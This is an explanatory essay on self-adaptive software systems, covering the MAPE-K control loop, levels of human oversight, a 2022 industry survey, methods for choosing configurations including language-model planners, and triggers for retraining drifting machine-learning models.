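# Self-adaptive software systems that decide when to retrain and reconfigure themselves, and human oversight of them

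## What a self-adaptive system is and why decisions are handed to it

A self-adaptive system is software that monitors itself and its environment and changes itself during operation to keep meeting its goals. A common example is a cloud service that rents more servers when traffic is heavy and gives them back at night. Such systems can change their settings, components, computing power or machine-learning models, and some recent ones can change their code. *Software Engineering for Intelligent and Autonomous Systems (SEfIAS)* (Gerasimou, Vogel and Diaconescu, 2019), the report of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, lists electrical grids, healthcare, finance, transport and robotics among the fields where software faces workloads and failures that are hard to predict.

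Engineers divide such a system into two parts. The managed system does the work for users, such as showing web pages, taking payments or moving a robot arm. The managing system observes the managed system and decides how to change it. A change to a running system's settings, components or resources is called a reconfiguration. Because the two parts are separate, a company can often add a managing system to a program it already owns, as long as the program exposes measurements to read and settings to change.

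### One pass through the loop

Most designs for a managing system follow a control loop known as MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge. Take an online shop that runs on four rented servers. The owner, who used to adjust the servers by hand, has just installed a managing system and given it two goals: answer every request within two seconds, and spend as little as possible on servers. On a normal evening the shop receives 200 requests a second. Then a television programme mentions it and the traffic doubles to 400. (The figures are only illustrative.)

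The monitor records the request rate, the load on each server and the time customers wait, which has climbed to four seconds. These measurements go into the knowledge, a store that the other activities share. The store also holds the owner's goals, a description of what is currently running, and a model that predicts how the shop would behave in another configuration. Suppose the model predicts that one server can handle 60 requests a second and still answer within two seconds.

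Analysis compares the measurements with the goals. Each of the four servers now receives 100 requests a second, so the shop can't meet the two-second goal without a change. Analysis may also have to estimate whether the surge will last, since a change that takes three minutes to carry out is wasted on a two-minute surge.

In the planning step, the system chooses what to change. Suppose the shop can run anything from two to twelve servers and can show either full pages or a light version without pictures. Each combination is an adaptation option, and the 22 options together form the adaptation space. Seven servers with full pages are enough, since 7 × 60 = 420. Eight would also be enough but cost more. If one server can handle 105 requests a second with light pages, the present four are enough and the bill doesn't rise, though customers see a poorer shop. Which option is better depends on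 the system's goals, not on any measurement. If the goals cover only speed and cost, the system will keep four servers and switch to light pages.

If the owner had also asked for full pages, the plan would be to run seven servers. The execution step would start three machines and send customers to each one only once it was ready, because sending traffic to a half-started server makes the delay worse. Then the loop runs again, and when traffic falls, it returns the extra machines.

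Loops of this kind are much older than software. *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* (Weyns, Schmerl and colleagues, 2021) compares MAPE-K with classical control engineering, the theory behind thermostats and cruise control. A classical controller is good at keeping a quantity at a set value despite disturbances, and engineers can formally check that it will stay stable. MAPE-K is better suited to trading response time against cost and to adding or removing components. The paper's design for a cloud business system uses both. A MAPE layer decides the number of machines on a scale of minutes and sets targets for simpler controllers beneath it, which adjust local parameters such as the number of threads, the parallel strands of work inside a service.

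The shop's problem is also close to a standard one in research. Znn.com is a simplified news site whose test environment sends it abnormally heavy traffic. *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes it as pioneering among the about 30 test systems and similar resources that researchers in the field have built over a decade.

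### IBM's argument from complexity

The loop comes from IBM, whose senior vice president of research, Paul Horn, introduced the idea behind it in a speech in March 2001. That October, IBM warned of a software complexity crisis in a manifesto. In their survey of the field, Huebscher and McCann trace the term "autonomic computing" to IBM in the same year. The term refers to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates breathing, digestion and pupil size without our attention.

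Two years later, *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), set out the full case. Some systems had tens of millions of lines of code, and skilled people had to install, configure, tune and maintain them. A large database might have hundreds of parameters that few people knew how to set, and tuning one subsystem could upset the rest. Diagnosing a serious failure could take a team of programmers several weeks. Companies were also connecting these systems to each other and to the internet, so architects could no longer anticipate how the components would interact and left those interactions to be dealt with at runtime. Kephart and Chess argued that this work would soon be too much for even the most skilled integrators. Better programming languages would not solve the problem on their own, because so far they had extended the size of the systems that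 architects could design. The only remaining option, they argued, was software that would configure, optimise, repair and protect itself according to high-level objectives from an administrator.

The premises are believable because they come from a company with large departments that traced and diagnosed failures. But the paper does not measure the limits of human ability, and it barely covers the possibility of building simpler systems. It is also a vendor's vision of its own market. Its architecture has lasted best. An "autonomic manager" controls a "managed element" by monitoring, analysing, planning and executing, with all four functions drawing on shared knowledge. Later papers mostly call these two parts the managing system and the managed system.

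Kephart and Chess wrote that self-management would greatly reduce human errors, but would also greatly magnify the consequences of any error people made in specifying goals, and that such errors would be very hard to trace. The online shop's owner has already made one by forgetting to mention the quality of the pages. A planner that follows only the two stated goals will show the light version every evening, whether or not there is a surge. Kephart and Chess concluded that engineers need to get the goals right and also make sure that systems behave reasonably when the goals are wrong.

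Their example is an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system reverts to its old version. A diagnostic component analyzes the log files and the dependencies between modules, infers which of the three caused the fault, and sends a report to a software developer, who debugs the module by hand.

Automation was then meant to reach no further than that last step. Software passes through requirements (settling what it should do), design, coding, testing, deployment (putting it into service) and operation. Software that contains a machine-learning model also goes through retraining, which means fitting all or part of the model again on newer data. A system may make decisions at any of these steps. Operation came first, with scaling, tuning and restarts, and was an easy place to start because the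 goals are numerical, fresh measurements arrive all the time, and an extra server is easy to remove. The accounting example extends the same idea to deployment and the tests around it. People kept control of requirements, design and coding until AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, began to take on the managing system's role there too.

### Speed, cost and the person as bottleneck

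For the online shop, speed is a stronger reason than complexity to hand decisions over. A competent administrator could work out that seven servers are enough, but by the time she has seen the alert, opened the dashboard, done the sum and started the machines, the customers may have left. Kephart and Chess made the same point about large systems, where demands change and conflict faster than anyone can respond.

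Cost is another reason to hand decisions to the system. A firm that can't adjust its capacity automatically has to pay for peak capacity all day. Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, surveyed practitioners in many branches of software. One described a data store sized for peak demand whose resources sit idle most of the time. When listing the benefits of self-adaptation, the practitioners mentioned savings in costs or computing resources 38 times.

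Another respondent complained that there was more data than people could process, so people had become the bottleneck for throughput. Weyns and colleagues addressed this concern in their guidelines for research artifacts, which advise against involving a person continuously in the adaptation process in industrial applications. Early research had limited people to setting high-level goals. Later work had them supply input and guide decisions, and some researchers then warned that people add uncertainty of their own.

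Gerasimou and colleagues argue that designers usually can't predict every situation a system will meet in a changing environment, so they can't write the right response to each one in advance. Somebody or something has to decide when the situation arises. This seems to me a more durable argument than the one about slow or expensive staff, since hiring more administrators would not solve the problem.

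The first objection to handing over decisions is that the administrator is still responsible for them, but once she stops making routine changes she loses the practice and the up-to-date knowledge of the system that she will need when it fails. The human factors standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires that users keep an active role through meaningful tasks, whatever the level of automation, on the ground that nobody can stay aware of a system's state passively. Kephart and Chess expected people to move to fewer, higher-level decisions. That only partly answers the objection, because a person who sets a system's goals still has to know how the system has acted on them.

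### How much to automate, and where the person stands

Automation can be partial. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions and ten levels of automation, and a system can operate at a different level for each function. The four functions correspond closely to the stages of the loop, as one possible arrangement at the shop shows.

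| Function | Part of MAPE-K | At the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Monitor | Fully automatic |
| Analysing information | Analyse | Fully automatic |
| Selecting a decision or action | Plan | The software proposes seven servers and the owner approves |
| Carrying out the action | Execute | Automatic once the owner has approved |

The owner performs the only function that weighs cost against quality, and she depends on the software for everything she knows when she does it. Calling this shop "75 per cent automated" would therefore be misleading.

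MITRE, a US research organisation, describes a simpler scale with five levels in its work on aviation. At the first level, the person decides and acts alone. At the second, the system makes suggestions, but the person still decides and acts. At the third, the system decides and acts if the person agrees. At the fourth, the person can only veto, and at the fifth, the person does nothing. The two common terms for human oversight fall in the middle of this scale. A human in the loop must approve or supply a decision before the system proceeds, while a human on the loop watches the system as it proceeds and can intervene.

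In practice, the two arrangements differ when nobody answers. If traffic doubles at three in the morning while the owner is asleep, the in-the-loop shop stays slow until she wakes. The on-the-loop shop buys three servers, which is right if the visitors are customers but wastes money if they are an attacker's machines.

Researchers disagree about how far the levels can be relied on. In a reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions diverge from real-life observations. They want the field to move from constrained, artificial experiments to the problems of real operating environments. The framework still provides good terms for stating which function a person holds, but it is much less useful for predicting how well the person will perform it.

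### Industry practice in 2022

The survey by Weyns and colleagues is the best source on what companies were doing with self-adaptive systems, and it describes the position in 2022. The researchers invited 355 practitioners between November 2020 and July 2022, and 184 replied. The findings on practice come from the 100 who had worked with a concrete self-adaptive system. The researchers sent the invitations to their own contacts, and several of them work on self-adaptation, so the sample may well lean towards companies that use it. The share of users is therefore weak evidence about industry as a whole, but the answers about how those users work are more informative.

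Of the hundred respondents, 78 used self-adaptation to optimise performance, 61 to automate tasks and 60 to deal with changes in the environment. Only 15 used it to follow changes in business goals. Asked to describe one system, respondents mentioned scaling 33 times and automatic parameter tuning 28 times. Less expected examples included a redundant railway system that reconfigures itself, a radio that selects its own channels and a robot that feeds mink according to what they left uneaten last time. Another 22 descriptions covered only monitoring and analysis, which strictly isn't self-adaptation because the software changes nothing.

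The methods of analysis were mostly simple. Practitioners mentioned statistics and similar data analysis 18 times, comparison with a threshold 16 times and learning 12 times. Automatic handling of machine-learning models was still mostly something they hoped for. They mentioned data management and machine learning 26 times as opportunities they thought industry had yet to exploit, and one blamed manual fine-tuning for delays in releasing new models.

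When asked about the degree of automation, 47 respondents reported a mix of semi-automated and fully automated solutions, 31 reported semi-automated ones and 19 reported fully automated ones. Two of the remaining three had no automation, and the third answered "fully-automated till first incident." The question did not cover which functions the software performed, although the framework of Parasuraman and colleagues suggests asking about them. Other answers show that almost all the companies had a mechanism for monitoring, but not all had one for analysis or for making the change. Twelve respondents described changes that people carried out or approved. At one mining operation, for example, an engineer had to approve the software's results before the plant teams acted on them.

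Fifty-two of the hundred respondents had faced risks at least sometimes while engineering these systems. One described how a series of automatic actions, each acceptable on its own, could cause an outage worse than the original fault. Others reported runaway bills from faulty scaling, or feared losing manual control.

Ninety-one practitioners answered a question about how they came to trust the systems. Extensive testing was mentioned most often (58 times), ahead of monitoring and alerts during operation (27) and human supervision (22). Verification, which in the research literature usually means a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property, got three mentions, and at least one of those meant checking by people. This reliance on testing conflicts with the reason for building such systems, because tests cover the situations that somebody thought of and self-adaptation is supposed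 to handle the others. For those other situations, practitioners had alerts and a person watching, so part of the work that the managing system took over from people returned to them as supervision.

Practitioners often wanted people to keep that role so that someone could act when something unexpected happened. Some companies, though, saw it as a stage on the way to further automation. One practitioner replied "Human supervision until confident", and another described relaxing supervision step by step once a system had gone live. This is close to the path that Kephart and Chess had sketched, in which software would first collect information, then advise, and then take over lower-level decisions as people came to trust it more. Weyns and colleagues likewise list the move from human in the loop to human on the loop as a goal for joint work between industry and researchers. The practitioners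 had no agreed test for when a system was ready for that move. When asked where research could help, one said they knew of no framework for determining what is safe to execute automatically.

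## How a running system chooses a new configuration

The safety of making a change automatically depends partly on how the system chose it. The managing system starts choosing when it detects that the managed system is failing to meet a goal, or predicts that it soon will fail. It then lists the adaptation options, predicts the effect of each, ranks them, carries out the best one and checks the result. Designs differ mainly in how they predict and rank, which also determines how much an engineer can guarantee about the outcome.

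### From a missed goal to a checked change

A reactive system acts only after it has missed a goal, while a proactive one forecasts the load and acts beforehand. Moreno, Cámara and colleagues, in *Proactive Self-Adaptation under Uncertainty*, call reactive systems myopic because they respond to each change without anticipating the next. If the online shop's servers take a minute to start, a system that starts one when customers are already waiting makes them wait another minute. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation*, consider forecasting most valuable where a missed goal would cause unacceptable losses or where a change takes a long time to take effect. Forecasting requires extra computation, and if a wrong forecast leads the shop to prepare for a surge that never comes, the shop pays for idle servers.

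The system needs quantitative goals to rank its options. Quin, Weyns and Gheibi (2023) distinguish three types in *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning*. A threshold goal sets a limit, such as a failure rate below 10 per cent. An optimisation goal is to minimise or maximise a value, such as minimising cost. A setpoint goal is to keep a value close to a target, such as 8 cents per request, give or take one cent.

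Suppose the shop sends each payment to its usual payment server and, if that fails, to a backup. It can rent one of three backups, and its rule combines a threshold with an optimisation goal by choosing the cheapest option that fails less than 1% of the time.

| Option | Cost per hour | Predicted failures | Failures if the prediction is 0.3 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
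| B | 14 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| C | 20 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

A breaks the limit. B and C both meet it, and B is cheaper, so the rule picks B. But if the predictions may be off by 0.3 points, B might fail 1.1% of the time, and then only C is certain to meet the limit. The owner pays 6 more an hour (43%) purely because the prediction is imprecise. She may do better to spend some of that money on a more accurate model.

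The current configuration also matters, because switching has a cost. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) found that most approaches rank options by expected benefit alone, and some also include the one-off cost of switching. That cost can reverse a decision. If moving from C to B saves 6 an hour but costs 4, and conditions will change again in half an hour, the shop loses money by switching. If the software contains a learned model, retraining the model can be one of the options, with its own cost and delay. Very few approaches estimate risk, meaning how likely a bad outcome is and how much harm it would do. The shop's rule doesn't estimate it either, since it counts a lost payment of 5 and a lost payment of 5,000 as one failure each.

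After the change, the monitor must check whether the prediction was right, which is slow when failure rates are small. B should lose 8 of 1,000 payments, but would lose 11 if its true failure rate were 1.1%. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the system needs several thousand payments to tell the two rates apart. A busy shop collects them quickly, but a network of sensors that sends a few dozen messages at a time may need many hours to send enough.

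### Fixed rules

The simplest method is to follow rules written in advance, such as "if the average response time passes 0.75 seconds, add a server". This needs no model of the system and almost no computing time, and an operator can read the rules to know what the software will do. But the rules don't guarantee that the action is a good one. Whoever writes them has to foresee each situation and guess the right threshold, and two rules that are sensible separately can undo each other's changes.

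Reactive rules do particularly badly when changes take effect slowly. In SWIM, a simulated web application similar to the news site Znn.com, a new server takes 60 seconds to start. The managing system can also turn down a "dimmer" so that a smaller share of pages carries optional content such as advertisements. *POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) replayed a recorded stretch of real web traffic on SWIM. Under the two sets of rules that come with the simulator, 29 and 35 per cent of responses were late. In an earlier study with the same traffic, 0.6 and 3.3 per cent were late under two planners that look ahead.

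### Utility functions

A utility function turns the predicted effects of each option into a single score, usually a weighted sum, and the system takes the option with the highest score. For the shop's payments, the score could be

score = −cost − w × failure percentage,

where the weight w is what the owner would pay per hour to avoid one percentage point of failures. If w is below about 3.3, A wins. Between 3.3 and 12, B wins, and above 12, C does. The method needs those weights, and most owners would struggle to say whether theirs is 3 or 4, although the answer decides between A and B.

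Choosing the configuration with the best score doesn't guarantee that the system meets any particular goal. With a weight of 2, it picks A and loses twice as many payments as the owner would tolerate, because the saving outweighs the lost payments in the score. Designers therefore often add penalties for crossing a limit. Cámara, Muccini and Vaidhyanathan, in *Quantitative Verification-Aided Machine Learning*, did this for battery-powered sensors that count people and cars at a street fair with about 25,000 visitors. Before weighting, their function adds one point for each unit of energy below the limit and subtracts a penalty for each unit above it. With a limit of 100 units and a penalty of 5 (again, illustrative figures), using 90 units scores 10 and using 110 scores minus 50. A penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, because a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh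 it.

Weights can also change with the situation. In one experiment on SWIM, Chen and colleagues gave revenue, cost and timeouts equal weight in normal traffic. At peak times they raised the weight of revenue to 0.6 and lowered the other two to 0.2 each. Changing this technical setting is a business decision. It may be right for a company that earns most of its money at peak times, but it also makes the system tolerate more timeouts when the most people are using the site.

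### Control theory

A controller based on control theory measures how far the system is from a target and changes the configuration to correct the difference. Filieri, Maggio and colleagues attribute software engineers' growing interest in control theory to its mathematical grounding (*Control Strategies for Self-Adaptive Software Systems*). An engineer can check before deployment whether the output will settle at a constant value (stability), how long that will take (settling time) and how far the output will stray from the target on the way (overshoot).

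The variant that suits the choice among configurations best is model predictive control. At each step, the controller looks H steps ahead and searches for the series of settings that makes the following sum as small as possible:

J = Σ [ Q × (y(i) − r(i))² + P × u(i)² ], for i = 0 to H − 1.

Here y(i) is the model's predicted output at step i, r(i) is the target, u(i) is the control setting, and Q and P are weights. The first term penalises distance from the target and the second penalises heavy resource use. The controller can also respect hard limits, such as a maximum of three servers. It applies only the first setting in the series, then measures the system and solves the whole problem again. This "receding horizon" lets the controller detect a poor prediction at the next measurement, before it has acted on the rest of the plan.

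All of this depends on a model that links settings to outputs. Comparing MAPE with control theory, Weyns and colleagues point out that industrial plants obey clear physical laws, but similar laws are hard to find for software.

Chen and colleagues measured how much an incomplete model reduces performance, using two controllers for the temperature, humidity and lighting of a simulated room. One controller's model included outside conditions such as the weather, and the other's left them out. Over 20 randomly generated environments, the controller with the fuller model achieved an average satisfaction score of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the other. Its scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.05 compared with 0.16, so most of the difference in the averages came from environments where the controller with the incomplete model scored especially low.

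In another test, the occupant went to sleep, so the right brightness fell from 100 to 0. The simpler controller could not change its target and left the lights at 100. Both controllers passed the test for stability. A proof of stability therefore shows that the system will settle, but not whether it will settle at the right value.

### Probabilistic model checking

Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical model of a system to compute how likely the system is to meet a stated property, or which choices best serve a goal. The model is often a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the states that may follow each action. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and the action taken.

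The shop's payments are a small example. A payment starts in the state "sent". The usual server accepts it with probability 0.92, which leads to the state "paid", and fails with probability 0.08, which leads to "first attempt failed". In that state the system has three actions, one for each backup. Backup A fails 25% of the time, B 10% and C 3.75%, and a second failure leads to the state "lost". The probability of losing a payment is the product of the two failure probabilities: 0.08 × 0.25 = 2% for A, 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8% for B and 0.08 × 0.0375 = 0.3% for C. These are the predictions in the table above.

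A strategy is a rule that sets the action in every state. Once it is fixed, only chance determines what happens next from each state, so the model becomes a Markov chain. A model checker such as PRISM, a widely used research tool, can compute the probability of losing a payment under one strategy or search for the strategy that minimises it. With four states, this can be done by hand. Real models can have millions of states with loops and repeated choices, and the tool accounts for every path through them, including rare ones that a test would probably miss.

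This method gives the strongest guarantee of those described here, but the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If the usual server has begun to fail 11% of the time and the model still uses 8%, the tool will report 0.8% for option B when the true figure is 1.1%, and the shop will break its limit even though the calculation is correct. The monitor therefore has to keep the model's probabilities current.

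The other weakness is the time it takes. One of Quin and colleagues' test systems is a health-monitoring service that can distribute its requests in 13,500 ways. Verifying all of them took around two hours for a single decision, even with statistical model checking, a faster technique that estimates probabilities from many simulated runs.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a reward after each one and gradually learns to prefer those that earn the highest rewards. A common form, Q-learning, keeps a table with a value for every pair of state and action. After each action, it moves the corresponding value part of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the best value available from the next state. Q-learning needs a reward and a lot of experience but no model of how the system works, which explains much of its appeal for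 software that nobody can describe in equations. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) reviewed 109 studies and found reinforcement learning among the dominant learning methods in the field, alongside classification and regression.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives no guarantee about any single decision. Unless the engineers have a good simulator, the shop's system can learn that option A loses too many payments only by using A and losing them. Hard limits are also difficult to build in, as Weyns and colleagues note, and a learned policy is often harder to explain than a list of rules. It may also fail in surroundings that differ from its training. Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, trained policies for a simulated robot on small maps and then used PRISM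 to check them on new maps, most of them larger. The policies met the requirements on 77 per cent of randomly generated maps and 60 per cent of maps with a regular layout. They failed on every map of one of the regular layouts.

One remedy is to have a model checker test each configuration the learner proposes. The managing system that Cámara and colleagues designed for the street fair uses Q-learning to choose whether the sensors control themselves individually, share one central controller, or form groups with local controllers. Before anything changes, a model checker computes the expected energy use and data traffic. If the proposal would break a limit, the checker rejects it, the learner receives a negative reward, and the system asks for another proposal. The combination did better than either technique alone. However, it again needs a formal model, so it loses the main convenience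 of reinforcement learning, which is working without one.

### Cutting down the adaptation space

Each new setting multiplies the number of options in the adaptation space. The health-monitoring service has 13,500 options because it combines one setting with five values, two with ten values each and three with three values each. Adding another setting with ten values would raise the total to 135,000. If the system has to verify every option before choosing, a few more settings make it impossible to decide in the time available. Designers therefore use machine learning to discard unpromising options first, so the system verifies only the rest.

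Researchers often test methods for choosing a configuration on DeltaIoT, a network of 15 wireless sensor nodes on the campus of KU Leuven in Belgium. The nodes relay their readings to a central gateway. Three of the nodes can each split their messages between two routes in six proportions, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 adaptation options. *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (2022) also uses a version with 4,096 options. Interference and traffic change constantly, and the goals conflict because a stronger signal loses fewer messages but uses more energy.

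Quin and colleagues simulated about three days of the 216-option network, with 300 opportunities to adapt. The system had to lose no more than 10 per cent of messages, keep delays under 5 per cent of the cycle time and use as little energy as possible. During the first 45 cycles, it verified every option and trained its learning models on the results. After that, one model removed the options it predicted would break a limit, and another ranked the rest by energy use. The system then verified at most 25 of these, plus a small random sample of the rejected options to correct the models' outdated predictions.

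The filter discarded 88.5 per cent of the options and saved 90.8 per cent of the analysis time. Average energy use rose by less than 0.1 per cent, from 12.719 to 12.727 millicoulombs, and the system missed its limits in no more cycles than one that verified every option. When the filter kept at most 10 options, it discarded 95.4 per cent and saved 96.4 per cent of the time, but the system missed its limits in seven cycles in which it would have met them with full verification.

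The good options were nearly always among the 25 kept. This matters more than the percentage discarded, since any method that keeps 25 options out of 216 discards 88 per cent of them. Keeping good options was still fairly easy on DeltaIoT, where a system that picked its options for verification at random used only about half a per cent more energy than the strictest learned filter, although it missed the limits in 28 cycles, compared with 12 for the filter.

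A filter also limits what the verification step can guarantee. The chosen option has still passed its check, but the filter may have discarded a better one, or the only acceptable one, and the system has no record of the loss. *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making* (2021) derives a theoretical bound on how far the best remaining option can fall short of the best overall, and compares it with measured losses on the 4,096-option network. An engineer can use such a bound to decide how much margin to leave below a limit, as with the 0.3 points in the shop example.

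### Language models inside the loop

All these methods require someone to translate a problem into thresholds, weights, equations or probabilities. Large language models may take over part of that work. The research roadmap by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, divides the possible benefits into greater autonomy in each part of MAPE-K and better support for the people who supervise the system. To increase autonomy, a language model can turn raw logs into structured data for the monitor, use software documentation to plan a change, or draft the formal model for a model checker. Several models in different roles can also discuss a plan or learn from failed attempts. To support supervisors, a language model can infer a user's preferences from feedback, explain a log or a decision, and help divide the work between person and machine.

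The roadmap is better evidence of researchers' hopes than of what works. Li and colleagues found little on the subject in the main conferences and journals on self-adaptation, so they took much of their material from neighbouring fields. Many of the uses they list had worked in robotics or general software engineering, but nobody had yet tested them in a complete adaptation loop.

In POLARIS, from December 2025, Pandey and colleagues tested a language model as the routine planner, alongside faster and simpler parts. If response time passes a critical threshold, a fast controller immediately applies a fixed rule. Otherwise the language model examines recent events, simulates the effect of a possible action with a statistical model, and proposes a change. A verifier accepts or rejects the proposal. Another language model periodically reviews past decisions and adjusts the planner's thresholds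 and instructions.

The table shows results on SWIM. Utility is a total score that rewards optional content and penalises late responses and extra servers. PLA, the planner by Moreno, Cámara and colleagues, uses probabilistic model checking, while CobRA uses model predictive control.

| System | Late responses | Responses with optional content | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (the better of two sets) | 28.8% | 91.1% | 2,647 |
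| PLA | 0.6% | 69.1% | 5,306 |
| CobRA | 3.3% | 89.0% | 5,378 |
| POLARIS with GPT-5 | 6.2% | 95.1% | 5,445 |
| POLARIS with GPT-OSS 20B | 5.4% | 89.1% | 5,406 |
| POLARIS with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.0% | 94.4% | 5,294 |
| POLARIS with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 85.3% | 5,093 |

POLARIS clearly beats fixed rules, but the figures from Pandey and colleagues don't support their conclusion that it consistently outperforms the alternatives. The best version scores 1.3 per cent higher than CobRA, but the two Gemini versions score below both CobRA and PLA, and every version has more late responses than either planner. Pandey and colleagues took the figures for CobRA and PLA from *Comparing Model-Based Predictive Approaches to Self-Adaptation*, by Moreno, Papadopoulos and colleagues, and did not run the two planners again, so such a small lead means little.

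POLARIS's main advantage may be that it is easier to set up. CobRA and PLA need experts to build a mathematical model of the system beforehand. POLARIS needs connections to the system, a written description of the system's goals and limits, a rule for emergencies, and a way to predict the effects of a change, which in the tests was a fairly simple statistical model.

Removing the model that reviews past decisions raised late responses in the Gemini 2.0 Flash version of POLARIS from 6 to 18 per cent. On SWITCH, a test system that chooses between image-recognition models, POLARIS cut the median response time from 0.132 to 0.096 seconds and the number of switches from 865 to 112, but the recognition models' average confidence fell from 0.729 to 0.688.

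POLARIS takes about 7.6 seconds to make a decision, while the controller of Chen and colleagues needed about a hundredth of a second in the simulated room. Several seconds are acceptable when a server takes a minute to start, but too long for settings that must track the load second by second. A more serious limitation is that the verifier in these experiments checked plans only against fixed limits, such as the maximum of three servers, so it could not detect a permitted plan that was likely to fail.

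Arya and colleagues (October 2026) close much of that gap by moving the language model out of the live decision. The model writes a short list of general rules for the simulated robot, which has to visit three places in order and avoid a moving obstacle. The robot's moves fail 30 per cent of the time, so the requirements are probabilities, such as reaching each place with a probability of at least 0.8. PRISM checks the rules on a few small maps and reports where they fail, and the language model revises them. Before each run, PRISM checks the finished list on the map the robot is about to enter, and the system uses the list only if it passes.

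In one worked example, a stored list scores 0.793 on one requirement, just below the required 0.8. The system rejects it and has the language model write another, which scores 0.822. An operator who watched the robot for a day would hardly notice the difference between 0.793 and 0.8, so people could not easily do this check themselves.

Rules written by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on 91 per cent of the random maps and 89 per cent of those with a regular layout, well above the learned policies. Repeated checking and repair produced most of the passes on the regular maps, where the model's first attempts passed on only 43 per cent. Checking a stored list of rules took a median of 2.7 seconds and writing a new one took about 13 minutes, so the method is worthwhile only when the system can reuse its rules. Three sets of stored rules each covered 30 or 31 of 36 runs, so reuse was usually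 possible.

The method failed on longer games of Pac-Man, where the rules had to keep a ghost from catching the player in more than 56 per cent of games. In 13 attempts, the system never wrote a list of rules that passed. When that happens, it postpones the run by default. Postponing can work for a robot, which can wait outside a building until someone finds a better plan, but an online shop in the middle of a surge has to run some configuration, even an unverified one.

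## How a system decides when to retrain a model

Retraining a machine-learning model is an adaptation option like adding a server, but its effect is harder to predict. A managing system can estimate what an eighth server will do from the seven already running. It can't test a retrained model until someone has paid to train it, and the new model may be no better than the old one. If the system retrains soon after a change, it has little new data to learn from, but if it waits, the old model will already have made most of the mistakes that retraining could have prevented.

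### What drift is

Suppose the online shop also uses a model to flag fraudulent payments. Engineers trained it on last year's payments, and this year it misses more fraud. The usual cause is drift, which means that the data, or the relation the model learned, has changed over time and made the model less accurate.

Let x be the details of a payment to a shop, and let y be its label, which records whether it was fraudulent. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of change. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of fraud given the details. It happens when thieves switch from one large purchase to many small ones, so that small purchases become suspicious. Covariate drift is a change in P(x) alone, for instance when the shop starts selling abroad and receives kinds of payment that were rare in the training data. Label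 shift is a change in P(y), the overall share of fraud. Concept drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, as when the same scam returns every December.

If a system only counts errors, a fault in the data can look just like drift. For example, if the checkout page starts recording amounts in cents instead of euros after an update, the model's errors will jump even though fraud hasn't changed. The right response is to repair the data, because retraining would fit the model to the fault.

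### Calendars, thresholds and detectors

The simplest approach is to retrain on a fixed schedule, such as every night or every month, whether or not anything has changed. A threshold trigger retrains when the error rate over the last few hundred predictions passes a limit, such as 27 per cent. A drift detector replaces the fixed limit with a statistical test.

A widely used detector is ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing. It keeps a list of recent results, with 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one. It cuts the list into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares the error rates of the two parts. If they differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, ADWIN reports drift and drops the older part. In the original version of the test, two parts of n predictions each must differ by more than

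√( ln(8n/δ) / n ),

where δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With δ = 0.002 and 500 predictions in each part, the error rate has to rise by about 17 percentage points before ADWIN reacts. With 5,000 in each part, about 6 points are enough. ADWIN therefore catches a sudden collapse quickly but needs a lot of data to notice a slow decline.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these triggers in 3,933 runs on artificial data, network traffic and loan records. Each run allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and a new model went into service only after a delay. The artificial streams had 10,000 examples, with the drift starting halfway. The table shows accuracy after that point for a model that stayed fixed between retrainings.

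| Trigger | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled retraining outperformed both triggers that react to errors, the error threshold and ADWIN, except under recurring drift, where the differences were small enough to be chance. The error threshold often wasted its budget on noise. When new models went into service quickly, it used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none afterwards. With a slower pipeline, its accuracy under abrupt drift rose from 49.3 to 71.7 per cent, because the system couldn't start a retraining while another was under way and so had more of its budget left when the drift came. ADWIN retrained too little, using only 30 per cent of its budget under gradual drift.

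Delay can also disrupt a fixed retraining schedule. With a budget of 20 retrainings, one was due every 500 steps. In one of the slower settings, each took 520 steps to train and deploy, so the system skipped every other one and completed only about ten.

Dasari's ranking calls for some caution because the main score, accuracy after the drift, gave no credit for unused retrainings. This favours a calendar trigger that uses nearly all of them. If the score included a penalty for each retraining, using fewer would count in ADWIN's favour.

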